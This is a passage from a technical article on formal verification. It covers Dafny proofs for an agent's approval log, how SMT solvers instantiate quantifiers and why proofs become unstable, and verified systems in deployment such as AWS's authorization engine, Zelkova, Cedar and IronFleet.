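    modifies this
    ensures Valid() && history == old(history)
  {
    log := log[n..];
  }
}
```

Valid, an invariant of the whole object, requires that the full history obey the approval rule and that every entry in the trimmed log appear in the history. Purging preserves both parts because it leaves the history unchanged and only removes entries from the log. In the matching version of Act, the search still reads the trimmed log. If it finds an approval there, the same approval is in the history, so the lemma applies to the history and shows that it stays safe after one more action. Act then adds the action to both records.

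The expression old(history) means the value history had when the method began. Without the condition history == old(history), a version of Purge that emptied both records would also satisfy the contract.

The repair changes how the agent behaves. Dafny does not let running code depend on ghost variables, so Act can't read the full history. After a purge removes an approval from the log, the agent refuses further actions on that object until somebody approves it again.

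### Every run and every predicate

Each contract covers one call, but the rule has to hold after any number of calls. The step from one to the other is induction, and in Dafny a lemma can carry it out by calling itself:

```dafny
lemma EveryStep(n: nat, P: nat -> bool)
  requires P(0)
  requires forall m: nat :: P(m) ==> P(m + 1)
  ensures P(n)
{
  if n > 0 {
    EveryStep(n - 1, P);
  }
}
```

Let P(n) mean that the history is safe after n calls. P(0) is true because the history starts empty, and P(m) implies P(m + 1) because every method preserves Valid. To prove P(n), the lemma calls itself to get P(n − 1) and then applies the step from P(n − 1) to P(n). This would be circular if a lemma could call itself with the same arguments, so Dafny checks that something gets smaller at every call. *Lecture 25* uses the same method to prove that the sum of two joined lists is the sum of the first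 plus the sum of the second. Its lemma calls itself on the first list with its first entry removed. Programmers rarely need to write EveryStep, because a main loop with Valid as its invariant performs the same induction.

P is a variable in this lemma, so the lemma holds for every predicate on the natural numbers. University of Maryland's *Logic in Dafny*, a set of slides based on material by Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Dafny's designer, Rustan Leino, shows that Dafny statements can quantify over predicates, over functions, and even over predicates that apply to other predicates. That makes Dafny's language a higher-order logic, in which one can define the chains of delegation that no first-order formula can express. Permission reaches b from a exactly when

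∀P ( P(a) ∧ ∀x ∀y ( P(x) ∧ Delegates(x, y) → P(y) ) → P(b) )

In other words, if a has any property that delegation always passes on, b has it too. In the earlier example, the property "is A or B" is the P that rules out a chain from A to C.

Z3 works in first-order logic, so Dafny's translation represents a function as a value, with an operation that applies it to an argument. Z3 does not generate new predicates by enumerating all possible ones, so the programmer usually has to name the relevant one.

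### Statements that Dafny can prove but not compile

Safe can be part of the running program even though it contains both kinds of quantifier. Its variables range over positions in a finite log, so the compiled code can check each position in turn. The same predicate can therefore be used in proofs and as a run-time monitor on finished logs.

Other statements have no such range. AppendIsSafe holds for every log and every object number, and no program could finish checking them all. Dafny accepts the statement in a proof, which reasons once about an arbitrary log, but will not generate code to evaluate it. The manual gives a smaller example, an expression that looks for an integer x with some property. Dafny can compile the expression with the range 0 ≤ x < 10, but without limits on x it can appear only in ghost code. A quantifier over all predicates on the integers is even harder to evaluate.

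### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. For Act, it starts with the verifier, which consists of Dafny's translation into Boogie, Boogie, and Z3. Interactive provers such as Lean build an explicit proof that a separate program can check. Bakšys and colleagues point out that Dafny produces no such proof, so its users rely on the solver's answer.

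The compiler is also part of the trusted base. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) explains that Dafny code is compiled first into a language such as C# and then into an executable program, and users have to trust the tools for both steps. Nezamabadi and colleagues report that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both the verifier and the compiler. A soundness bug in the verifier can cause it to accept a false claim.

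Nezamabadi and colleagues show that the trusted base can shrink. They built a verification condition generator and a compiler for a part of Dafny that includes loops, arrays and recursive methods, and proved both correct in the interactive prover HOL4. Their compiler produces code in CakeML, a language whose own compiler has a correctness proof. For one small recursive function, they proved that the compiled CakeML function meets its Dafny specification. However, they proved the verification conditions in HOL4 without an SMT solver, an approach that scales poorly. For this reason, they did not attempt the conditions for their array search, the example closest to Act.

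The proof also depends on code outside Dafny. A real agent would delete a file by calling an external method, and Dafny assumes that this method satisfies its postcondition. If the method deletes the whole folder instead, the proof still succeeds. Dafny enforces preconditions only on callers that it verifies, so a Python program could call the compiled Act with an unsafe log. Because Safe compiles, the programmer can catch this with the statement "expect Safe(log)", which checks the rule when the program runs. Other code has to decide when a user's message counts as an approval, and the proof takes that code's log entries as given. The proof doesn't cover deletions that bypass Act.

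Finally, Dafny lets programmers assume facts without proving them. A lemma without a body is an axiom, and the Maryland slides warn that it is surprisingly easy to write axioms that contradict each other. One faulty example states that Factorial(n) = n × Factorial(n − 1) but omits the condition n > 0. Combined with the usual axiom Factorial(0) = 1, this gives 1 = 0 × Factorial(−1) = 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny could use these two axioms to prove that even the version of Act without a check satisfies its contract. The command "dafny audit" lists assumed lemmas, external contracts and parts of the program that the verifier has skipped. Another option warns when a proof depended on contradictory assumptions, which the dafny-lang community describes as a sign that the proof may be vacuous.

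SPARK, which is based on Ada, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, also combine contracts with automatic provers, and their users face similar choices about what to trust. According to AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, SPARK's verifier reports the checks that it can't prove. Some are false alarms, and the programmer can improve the contracts, change the settings, or record a justification and suppress the message. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists assumed statements, axioms and functions whose bodies the verifier does not examine. Dafny does not support concurrency, while *Lecture 25* describes preliminary support for it in Verus. This would matter if several agents shared one log. Another agent could purge the log after Act had found an approval but before it added the action, and the Dafny proof assumes that nothing changes the log in between.

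## How an SMT solver handles "for all", and when it fails

A log can have any length, so Z3 can't check the approval rule by writing out every case. Instead, it uses instantiation, which means applying a "for all" formula to one particular term, such as a named position in the log. Proving that Act can safely append an approved action takes six instantiations, however long the log is.

### Six instantiations

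Let L be the old log, n its length and M the new log. At the line that appends the action, Z3 has four facts:

- The old rule: ∀i ( 0 ≤ i < n ∧ L[i] is irreversible → ∃j ( 0 ≤ j < i ∧ L[j] = Approval(L[i].obj) ) )
- The search result: 0 ≤ k < n and L[k] = Approval(o)
- The copy axiom: ∀i ( 0 ≤ i < n → M[i] = L[i] )
- The new entry: M[n] = Irreversible(o)

Z3 adds the negation of what it has to prove. If the new log breaks the rule, some position in it holds an irreversible action with no earlier approval. Z3 calls that position i₀, so 0 ≤ i₀ ≤ n, M[i₀] is irreversible, and the negated claim is

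∀j ( 0 ≤ j < i₀ → M[j] ≠ Approval(M[i₀].obj) )

Suppose first that i₀ is an old entry, so i₀ < n. The copy axiom at i₀ gives M[i₀] = L[i₀], so the old log has the same irreversible action there. The old rule at i₀ then gives an earlier approval for it, at a position that Z3 names j₀. The copy axiom at j₀ puts that approval in the new log too, which contradicts the negated claim at j₀.

In the other case, i₀ is the new entry, so i₀ = n and the action is on object o. The copy axiom at k implies that M[k] is an approval for o, which contradicts the negated claim at k. Both cases are impossible, so the solver returns unsat and the new log is safe. The proof used the copy axiom three times, the negated claim twice and the old rule once.

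In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) follow a similar proof through a small SMT solver they wrote for program verification. Their example is a loop that computes an upper bound for a list of numbers, and its proof needs a single instantiation. The SAT solver splits the cases, the arithmetic solver works out that a whole number from i up to but not including i + 1 must be i, and a third component tracks which terms are equal. Their simplified query fits on less than a page, but the one Verus generates is about 6,000 lines long because it includes axioms for vectors and other standard constructs. Most of the difficulty is in picking the few useful instances out of all the possible ones.

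### Ways of choosing the instances

If a formula has no quantifiers and its theories are decidable, a SAT solver and theory solvers are enough to decide it. Müller and Matheja explain that for linear arithmetic, the solver always stops with "sat" or "unsat", and both answers are conclusive. A "for all" over the integers has infinitely many instances, so no solver can check them all one by one.

Program verifiers mostly use triggers, which are term patterns attached to "for all" formulas. The solver instantiates a formula whenever it has a term that fits the formula's trigger. If the copy axiom has the trigger M[i], the term M[i₀] makes the solver apply the axiom at i₀. The search for matching terms is called E-matching (E for equality) because it takes known equalities into account. Given c = g(3), the term f(c) fits the pattern f(g(x)) with x = 3. Shah and colleagues trace the method to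 Simplify, a prover that Detlefs, Nelson and Saxe described in 2005 and that became the model for later solvers.

Every instance follows from the formula it came from, so a contradiction between instances proves that the original formulas can't all be true. If the solver runs out of trigger matches without finding a contradiction, it has checked only some of the instances and has to answer "unknown". Triggers alone can't confirm a counterexample to a claim that involves "for all".

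Model-based instantiation can confirm that a candidate solution satisfies every "for all" formula. The solver builds a complete candidate interpretation and checks, for each formula, whether any value makes it false. If one does, the solver adds the instance for that value and builds a new candidate. Otherwise, the candidate is a genuine solution. For example, with the faulty version of Act that never looks for an approval, a candidate with n = 0 and i₀ = 0 describes an empty log to which Act adds an unapproved action. The old rule covers positions from 0 up to but not including n, so when n = 0 there is no position that could make it false, and the solver can answer "sat" with a trustworthy counterexample. A solver with only triggers may arrive at the same empty log but can't confirm that it satisfies the old rule, which is one reason to treat Dafny's counterexamples as hints.

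Model-based instantiation may also run forever or produce a candidate model that is too hard to check. Müller and Matheja ask Z3 whether there is a function f such that f(x) · f(x) = x whenever x ≥ 0 and f agrees with the square root at one positive number. The square root function satisfies both conditions, but Z3 returns "unknown".

Enumerative instantiation needs no patterns. It substitutes the available terms for the variable one by one, so it would eventually try j₀ and k in the copy axiom. In pure first-order logic, systematic enumeration eventually finds any contradiction, but this is not guaranteed for arithmetic with uninterpreted predicates. The method can confirm a counterexample only after it has tried every term, which requires a finite number of terms, as in the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. Like grounding, it can produce an enormous number of instances.

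According to Shah and colleagues, verifiers typically switch off both the model-based and the enumerative methods. Sundance has neither and relies on triggers. It proved 90.2% of 4,086 Verus queries that its team had not used during development, each within a minute, and 73.7% of 11,674 Dafny queries. Z3 proved 99.8% and 98.0%, but the comparison favors Z3 because all the queries came from projects whose developers had already rewritten anything that Z3 couldn't prove.

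### A trigger that never matches

The six-step proof can fail even though the claim is valid. Suppose the trigger for both the copy axiom and the negated claim is a lookup in the new log, M[·], and the trigger for the old rule is a lookup in the old log, L[·].

If i₀ is an old entry, M[i₀] is present from the start, so the copy axiom fires and produces L[i₀]. That term triggers the old rule, which produces the name j₀ and the term L[j₀]. Either of the last two steps would create M[j₀], but neither can start without it, and nothing else has produced it. The other case gets stuck in the same way, with L[k] present and M[k] missing. The solver runs out of matches and returns "unknown".

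The assertion `longer[j] == log[j]` in the lemma AppendIsSafe solves this. The copy axiom already implies it, but the assertion contains the missing term, and once that term exists, both triggers match. Giving the copy axiom L[i] as a second trigger, so that a match with either M[i] or L[i] is enough, would also work. But every lookup in the old log would then create a lookup in the new one, so in a method that appends a hundred entries, each lookup in the first log would lead to lookups in a hundred later versions.

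Proofs depend heavily on such hints. In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) removed the assertions, lemmas and explicit uses of lemmas from the example programs that come with Why3, another verification tool. The verification conditions were still provable in principle, but the success rate of Why3's strongest automatic mode, which tries Z3 and four other provers on each condition, fell from about 99% to about 62%.

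### A trigger that never stops matching

A looser trigger can cause the opposite failure. Take the rule

∀x ( f(x) < f(f(x)) )

with the trigger f(x), and suppose that the term f(3) occurs somewhere in the query. The solver applies the rule at 3 and gets f(3) < f(f(3)). The new term f(f(3)) also fits the trigger, with x = f(3), so the solver gets f(f(3)) < f(f(f(3))), and so on without end. This is a matching loop. The rule is consistent, since f(x) = x + 1 satisfies it, so the loop itself never produces a contradiction.

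The stricter trigger f(f(x)) prevents the loop, because the rule then applies only where a term like f(f(3)) already exists, and applying it creates no new terms. But it also makes the solver miss some proofs. For example, to prove that some value of f is greater than f(3), the solver looks for a contradiction from the negation, ∀y ( f(y) ≤ f(3) ), which has the trigger f(y). With the loose trigger on the rule, the solver derives f(3) < f(f(3)), then matches f(y) with the new term f(f(3)) to get f(f(3)) ≤ f(3), a contradiction after two instantiations. With the strict trigger, the rule never applies because the only term is f(3), so the solver returns "unknown".

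In *Trigger Selection Strategies to Stabilize Program Verifiers*, Leino and Pit-Claudel identify matching loops as a significant cause of unpredictable verification times. They address this by choosing triggers in the verifier instead of the solver, so that the verifier can detect and avoid these loops.

Some loops are useful, so solvers usually limit their depth instead of forbidding them. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use the rule f(x + 1) > f(x) with the facts f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0. The loop produces instances at 0, 1 and 2, which give f(0) < f(1) < f(2) < f(3) and so contradict the two facts. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and a term that an instantiation creates is one level deeper than the deepest term that instantiation matched. A limit of 3 allows this proof and still cuts off an endless chain.

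Verifiers can make rules that create more terms use up the limit faster. The same researchers add a second rule, f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x), which creates two new terms each time, and count each use of it as three levels. The solver can now reach f(2) by using the new rule once, at depth 3, or the first rule twice, at depth 2. The final step from f(2) to f(3) stays within the limit only if the solver has recorded depth 2 for f(2). In Z3, the recorded depth could depend on which route the solver explored first, and so could whether it returned "unsat" or "unknown".

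### Proofs that break after a harmless change

A solver's search order can depend on the sequence of formulas in the query, the names of its symbols and a random seed. Renaming a variable may therefore make an unrelated proof fail. Researchers call this proof instability.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured instability on 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects. They altered each query in three ways that preserve its meaning: shuffling its assertions, renaming its symbols and changing the solver's random seed. They ran 60 variants of each kind with a 60-second time limit. A query counted as unstable if the solver proved between 5% and 95% of its variants, or if the three kinds of change led to different classifications. They used statistical tests to allow for the small samples and set aside queries whose variants merely finished close to the time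 limit.

The latest version of Z3 at the time was unstable on 2.6% of the queries. The worst project was a Dafny version of Komodo, a program that isolates sensitive software from the rest of a machine, with 103 unstable queries out of 2,054. That is only 5%, but a project counts as verified only when all its proofs succeed. If an edit disturbed all 103 queries and each had an independent 95% chance of still succeeding, all 103 would succeed together after only about one in 200 such edits.

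Raising the time limit to 150 seconds let the solver prove more of the hardest queries, but the share of unstable queries stayed about the same. Changing the seed, which Dafny and the verification language F* had long offered as a stability test, missed many unstable queries. Shuffling alone exposed 36.9% of the unstable Komodo queries, and reseeding alone 3.9%.

A second version of Komodo uses only a decidable part of first-order logic, and 0.52% of its queries were unstable, compared with 4.27% for the Dafny version after Zhou and colleagues removed queries about a feature the second version lacks. This suggests that decidable specifications are also more stable, although the two versions differ in other respects. The figures as a whole probably understate the instability programmers face, because a finished project no longer contains the unstable proofs its developers noticed and fixed.

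Verus seems to do better. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that *Mariposa*'s method found no unstable queries among 363 from one Verus project and 5 among 1,472 from another. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) looks beyond program verification languages. Evans, Hansen and Shorter produced 60,000 variants by shuffling the assertions in queries from two kinds of bug-finding tool and from a solver competition. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. Among queries picked for their difficulty, the share reached 29% for Z3 on one source. They judged most queries by how much the running time varied, using a threshold they call arbitrary, so their percentages are not comparable with those from *Mariposa*. Queries that took longer on average also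 varied more relative to their average running time, which is more informative than the percentages.

#### Remedies

One remedy for instability is to filter irrelevant context out of a query before the solver starts. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues built a tool that does this, and in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* they attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant context. This is plausible because a typical query includes thousands of lines of standard axioms, and each axiom with a trigger can produce useless matches.

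*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) takes another approach, rewriting each query into a standard form so that renamed and reordered versions become identical. A perfect standard form would make such changes harmless, but Evans and colleagues note that computing one is hard, so the method uses an approximation that usually works. *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, instead diagnoses and repairs individual proofs after they fail.

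Careful programmers can also avoid most of these problems by hand. The developers of vWasm, a compiler verified in F*, chose triggers themselves, used few quantifiers and switched off nonlinear arithmetic. Only 4 of its 1,755 queries were unstable in the *Mariposa* study, but few development teams can do that much manual work.

In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues conjecture that instability often comes from engineering problems that solver developers can fix. They dispute the assumption behind many of these remedies, that instability is a fundamental limit of the method. Their later work on depth partly supports the conjecture. They made Z3 keep the smallest depth it finds for a term, whichever route it explores first, a change included in Z3 from version 5.0. On 5,500 variants of 55 queries, most of them known to be unstable, the number of "unknown"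 answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so almost a third of the runs still gave no answer.

#### Solver upgrades

Upgrading the solver can also break proofs, even if the program hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable under one version of Z3 and unstable under another released a year later. They traced 115 of them to a single ten-line change to the order in which Z3 sorts the parts of an "or". More recently, the Verus developers upgraded Z3 from version 4.12.5 to version 4.16.0. Shah and colleagues report that this broke some proofs in the standard library, the test suite and six projects built on Verus.

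Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a case from AdaCore, where he is chief product officer. Seven years earlier, he had proved the correctness of SPARK code that copies data securely between memory buffers. The latest prover could no longer prove the same code. He expected to spend several days adding and adjusting assertions to fix this, and had been putting it off for years. An AI agent with access to the code and the prover repaired the proof in about an hour, after a few high-level hints. This is a single example from a company that sells the tools, and the code already contained much of the reasoning that the proof needed. It does show that a proof can need repair when the prover is updated, even if the code has not changed.

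### "Unknown" answers and wrong answers

The failures described so far are safe in that they never lead a verifier to accept a false claim. If Z3 returns "unknown" or runs out of time, Dafny reports that it couldn't prove the postcondition. The programmer loses time and may be tempted to replace the proof with an assumption, but the tool has not certified anything.

A soundness bug in the solver, by contrast, can make Dafny accept an incorrect program. Without its check, Act is incorrect, and the empty log is a counterexample. If a bug made Z3 answer "unsat" anyway, Dafny would accept the method, and its output would look the same as for a correct proof. If Z3 wrongly answered "sat", Dafny would only reject a correct program.

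Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs. A tester may give the same formula to two solvers and look for disagreement, but this misses errors that both solvers share and can't test a feature that only one of them has. A tester can also generate formulas whose answer is known in advance. For example, if the tester picks x = 3 and y = 5 and writes only conditions that these numbers satisfy, a solver that answers "unsat" must have a bug. Zhou and colleagues note that most work on testing SMT solvers looks for soundness bugs. Such testing has found errors in existing solvers, but it can't show that none remain.

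For each answer, the solver writes out its reasoning as a proof certificate, which a smaller program checks. A certificate for the six-step proof would list the names i₀ and j₀, the six instances, the facts about arithmetic and equality, and the split into two cases. Checking that each instance is a correct substitution is easy, even though finding the right instances is hard. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found them, so a bug in the search can't make a correct checker accept a false claim.

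SMT solvers such as Z3 can produce proof certificates, but Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check them. One obstacle is that turning on proof production can lower Z3's success rate, which fell from 98.0% to 66.5% on the Dafny queries but hardly changed on the F* queries. Z3's certificates are also coarse and don't cover all of its features.

Sundance produces a certificate for every "unsat" answer and proved more of the Dafny queries than Z3 did with certificates. It has about 13,600 lines of code, compared with about 519,000 for Z3, and leaves out nonlinear arithmetic, strings and fixed-width machine numbers. In the evaluation, the certificate for every proof passed its check except one, which timed out. The checker can call other SMT solvers to confirm individual steps in arithmetic and other theories, so users still have to trust those solvers, though on much smaller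 questions. They also have to trust Dafny's translation, because a certificate covers only the formula that the solver received.

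## The record in deployed software

Since early 2024, Amazon Web Services has used an authorization engine verified in Dafny to decide who may do what on its cloud platform. More than 200 services together call the engine over a billion times a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe the four years of work behind it.

### Amazon's authorization engine

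AWS customers write policies, which consist of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. Given a list of policies and a request, the engine returns "explicit deny" if any matching statement denies the request, "allow" if at least one matching statement allows it and none denies it, and "implicit deny" if no statement matches.

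The previous engine, written in Java, had run for about a decade, and its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not disrupt existing customers. They first considered verifying the Java code directly, but the available tools struggled with its exceptions and mutable state. They decided to write a new engine in Dafny and compile it to Java.

The Dafny code contains the engine in two forms. The specification, Evaluate, is a short function that anyone who knows the rules can read. The implementation, called FastEvaluate here, is longer and much faster. For example, the specification's method of matching text against wildcards can take exponential time, while the implementation's takes quadratic time. Each method in the implementation has a postcondition that it returns the same value as the matching function in the specification. Together, these postconditions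 mean that for every list of policies ps and every request r,

∀ps ∀r ( FastEvaluate(ps, r) = Evaluate(ps, r) )

The team also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, many of them promises from AWS's documentation. One is that a denial overrides any permission:

∀ps ∀r ∀p ∀s ( p ∈ ps ∧ s ∈ p ∧ Matches(s, r) ∧ Deny(s) → Evaluate(ps, r) = ExplicitDeny )

Here p is a policy in the list and s is a statement in that policy. If a lemma like this had been false, it would have meant that either the specification was wrong or the old engine did something its users didn't expect.

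The specification and proofs take up 11,570 lines, compared with 2,751 for the implementation. Another 1,557 lines are axioms about how the Java libraries behave.

Writing and proving the Dafny code took only about a third of the effort. Another third went into a new compiler, because Dafny's own compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The engineers who ran the old engine needed to review the Java without learning Dafny. The new compiler accepts only part of Dafny and translates it almost line by line. The team did not prove the compiler correct, but they ran it on randomly generated programs and compared the results with those of Dafny's standard compilers, which exposed several bugs.

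Proof instability added to the work. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed some deployments by up to 14 days. At the worst point, the team's checks flagged 41 verification conditions as unstable. Rewriting the proofs to rely less on the solver reduced this to 4, but the text-handling module's proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

### Comparing the new engine with the old

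The remaining third of the effort went into testing. Dafny could prove that the implementation matched the specification, but not that the specification matched the old engine. The old engine had no formal description, so the team had to check the match by running both and comparing the results.

The team began with randomly generated policies and requests. A random request almost never matches a random policy, so most tests would have ended in an implicit deny and exercised very little code. The team therefore wrote generators that made matches likely. After about three person-months, they had found and corrected 13 differences between an early version of the specification and the old engine.

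Throughout 2023, the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, a method called shadow testing. The old engine's answer took effect, and the system recorded any disagreement. The team began with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased to all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to simplify the proofs, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. The old engine kept them, which occasionally changed the answer. Without shadow testing, these flaws in the specification would have reached the live system despite correct proofs.

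The eighth and final test version matched the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS then switched to the new engine and kept the old one running as the shadow for another month, again without finding a difference. On average, the new engine cut response times by 65%.

AWS could test whether the specification was correct because it treated the old engine's behavior as the standard. The team restored the milliseconds even though they had seen no need for them.

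### Whether one policy allows more than another

Even a correct engine will enforce a badly written policy. AWS looks for such policies with Zelkova, which translates policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues present it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*.

One of their examples is a university course folder that contains an exam and its answers. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can check whether Y allows every request q that X allows:

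∀q ( X(q) → Y(q) )

The solver looks for a request that X allows and Y refuses. It finds none, because the only requests for these files that Y refuses are from students seeking the answers, and X refuses those too. It then looks for a request that Y allows and X refuses, and finds a stranger's request to read the answers. Y allows this because its exception covers only students, which leaves the answers open to everyone else.

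This question suits an SMT solver well. The solver only has to look for one request that satisfies the question's negation, so it has no "for all" to instantiate and needs no triggers. The main difficulty is the wildcards in policies, which make the problem PSPACE-complete. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. For example, Z3 and another solver, CVC4, failed to determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each star stands for any run of characters. AWS extended Z3 with a method that always settles such questions, and Zelkova runs Z3, CVC4 and the extended Z3 at once and takes the first answer. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. When Backes and colleagues wrote, AWS was running it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

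Customers can write the property they want in the policy language. The university could write a policy that allows file reads only from its own network and puts no limit on other actions. Zelkova would then check whether the policy in force allows anything that this one does not.

Zelkova also detects a case of vacuous truth. One policy for a message queue lets anyone send messages, although it appears to accept them only from a source called "mytopic". Its condition uses an operator that requires every source named in the request to be "mytopic", and a request that names no source satisfies this automatically. Zelkova correctly marks the queue as open to the world.

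AWS first had to define "open to the world". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains the definition. AWS extracts the trusted parties that a policy names, such as accounts, networks and users, and treats the policy as public if it grants access to anyone outside this small set. IP addresses complicate this, because counting each address as a separate party can make an acceptable policy look public.

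Many customers can't write down the properties they want. According to SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, a later AWS tool called IAM Access Analyzer instead finds properties of the existing policies and asks customers which ones they intended. A proof about one policy can also be misleading when several apply. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025) point out that AWS combines several types of policy that can interact, and present a tool that analyzes them together.

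### Cedar and its move from Dafny to Lean

AWS also created Cedar, an open-source policy language that developers can use in their own applications. AWS has since chosen it to control AI agents on its Bedrock AgentCore platform.

Cedar's production code is in Rust, and its developers have not proved that code correct. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that they wrote a short, runnable model of the Cedar language and proved properties of the model. Every day they run the model and the Rust code on millions of random inputs and compare the results. They rejected direct proofs about the Rust code because verification tools couldn't handle enough of Rust. Chakarov and colleagues argue that their engine offers higher assurance because a compiler produces its running code from verified code.

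Cedar's validator checks policies before anyone uses them. The hardest property to prove is that evaluating a policy it accepts never causes a type error on any valid request. Suppose a policy refers to a document's "pwner" instead of its "owner". Evaluating it causes an error, and Cedar ignores policies that cause errors. If the policy forbids something, ignoring it could grant access that its author meant to block.

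The model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust. Writing the model and proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which could have made it run forever. Testing found another 21 bugs. Ten were disagreements between the Rust code and the model, eight were in code that reads or formats policies, and three involved policies that were accepted but still caused type errors. The developers had no model of the code that reads policies, so only testing could have found its bugs.

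The first version of the model was in Dafny. Cedar's 2023 proposal, *Port Cedar formalization to Lean*, explains why the developers wanted to replace it. Dafny's automation worked well for basic properties such as "a denial overrides a permission", whose proofs were no longer than about 200 lines. The validator proof took about 2,000 lines. It quantifies over every policy that can be written in the language, so it has to cover each way of building a larger policy from smaller parts. The developers concluded that such proofs had to be very detailed to stay reliable and easy to maintain, and that an interactive prover was better suited to them.

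AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* gives further reasons for choosing Lean. Lean runs the model quickly, which matters when comparing millions of test results. It also has a large library of existing proofs, and users have to trust only the small program that checks each proof. The new validator proof is 4,686 lines long, more than twice the length of the old one, and took 18 person-days. Lean checks all of Cedar's proofs in about three minutes.

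Cedar, like Zelkova, uses SMT solvers to compare policies. *Cedar* (2024) reports that its translation into formulas is decidable, sound and complete, so the solver finds every real problem and reports no false ones. The result is notable because Cedar policies can test whether something belongs to a group through any chain of parent groups, and first-order logic can't define chains of unlimited length. *Cedar* attributes the result to deliberate limits on what policies can express and to facts that the validator guarantees.

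An error in the translation could still make these answers wrong. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that such errors can be subtle and hard to catch by testing. AWS describes how Cedar's developers therefore wrote the translation in Lean and proved it correct. According to *Lean*, an overview of the prover's uses, the developers still have to trust the solver and the code that passes formulas to it.

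### Distributed systems, smart contracts and aircraft

The IronFleet research project used Dafny to verify systems spread over several machines, including one that uses a version of Paxos to make a group of machines behave like a single reliable one. Padon and colleagues verified only the design of such protocols, whereas IronFleet's proofs cover the running code, down to the bytes of each network packet. They hold even if the network loses, reorders or duplicates packets. IronFleet also proved that the system eventually makes progress. A requirement that every request eventually gets a reply has the same form as the approval rule, except that a reply comes after the request, while an approval comes before the thing it approves.

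ConsenSys, a blockchain company, used Dafny to specify the Ethereum virtual machine, which runs small programs called smart contracts that often control money. Bakšys and colleagues list the specification among Dafny's large-scale applications, along with a file system from VMware. It defines what each instruction does. This doesn't prove anything about a particular contract, but it lets developers state and prove, for example, that no sequence of calls to a contract lets someone withdraw more than they paid in.

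Industry has used SPARK since the 1990s, particularly in aerospace and rail. A typical SPARK proof shows that no input can make a program divide by zero or read outside an array. In civil aviation, such proofs can count towards certification. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets verification objectives that developers traditionally meet with reviews and tests. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal proof for some of these objectives if they justify the method and its assumptions. They still have to run some tests on the computer used in the aircraft. The European railway standard EN 50128 also recommends formal methods for the most critical software.

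### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet and two other research systems, Verdi and Chapar, both verified in the interactive prover Coq. They found 16:

| System | Code connecting it to the outside | Specification | Verification tools |
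|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The connecting code sends messages and writes to disk on behalf of the verified program. It is usually a few hundred lines long, and the proofs assume that it works correctly. Verdi's connecting code could handle a request only if it arrived from the network in one piece, so the server crashed when a request arrived in parts. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent packets by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Nine of the 11 bugs in connecting code could make a server crash or hang.

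One of these failures occurred while a Verdi server was running verified code. If the server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

The IronFleet specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The code filtered out duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. In the modified version, a duplicated packet could make a counter increase twice after a single request to add one.

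The most alarming bug was in the tool that ran Dafny on IronFleet's files. The tool stopped reading Dafny's output after the error summary, so it missed a later message that Z3 had crashed and would report any program as correct, even one containing a plainly false statement. Z3 did crash in the released version of IronFleet, because the package included incompatible libraries.

#### The defenders' reply

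The developers confirmed all the problems that Fonseca and colleagues reported, but disputed how to interpret some of them. The IronFleet developers said they already knew that their specification did not require requests to run exactly once, and that they had not proved this property. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee held as long as the network behaved as their proof assumed. Both replies are fair defenses of the proofs, but they would not help a user who expected more from the system.

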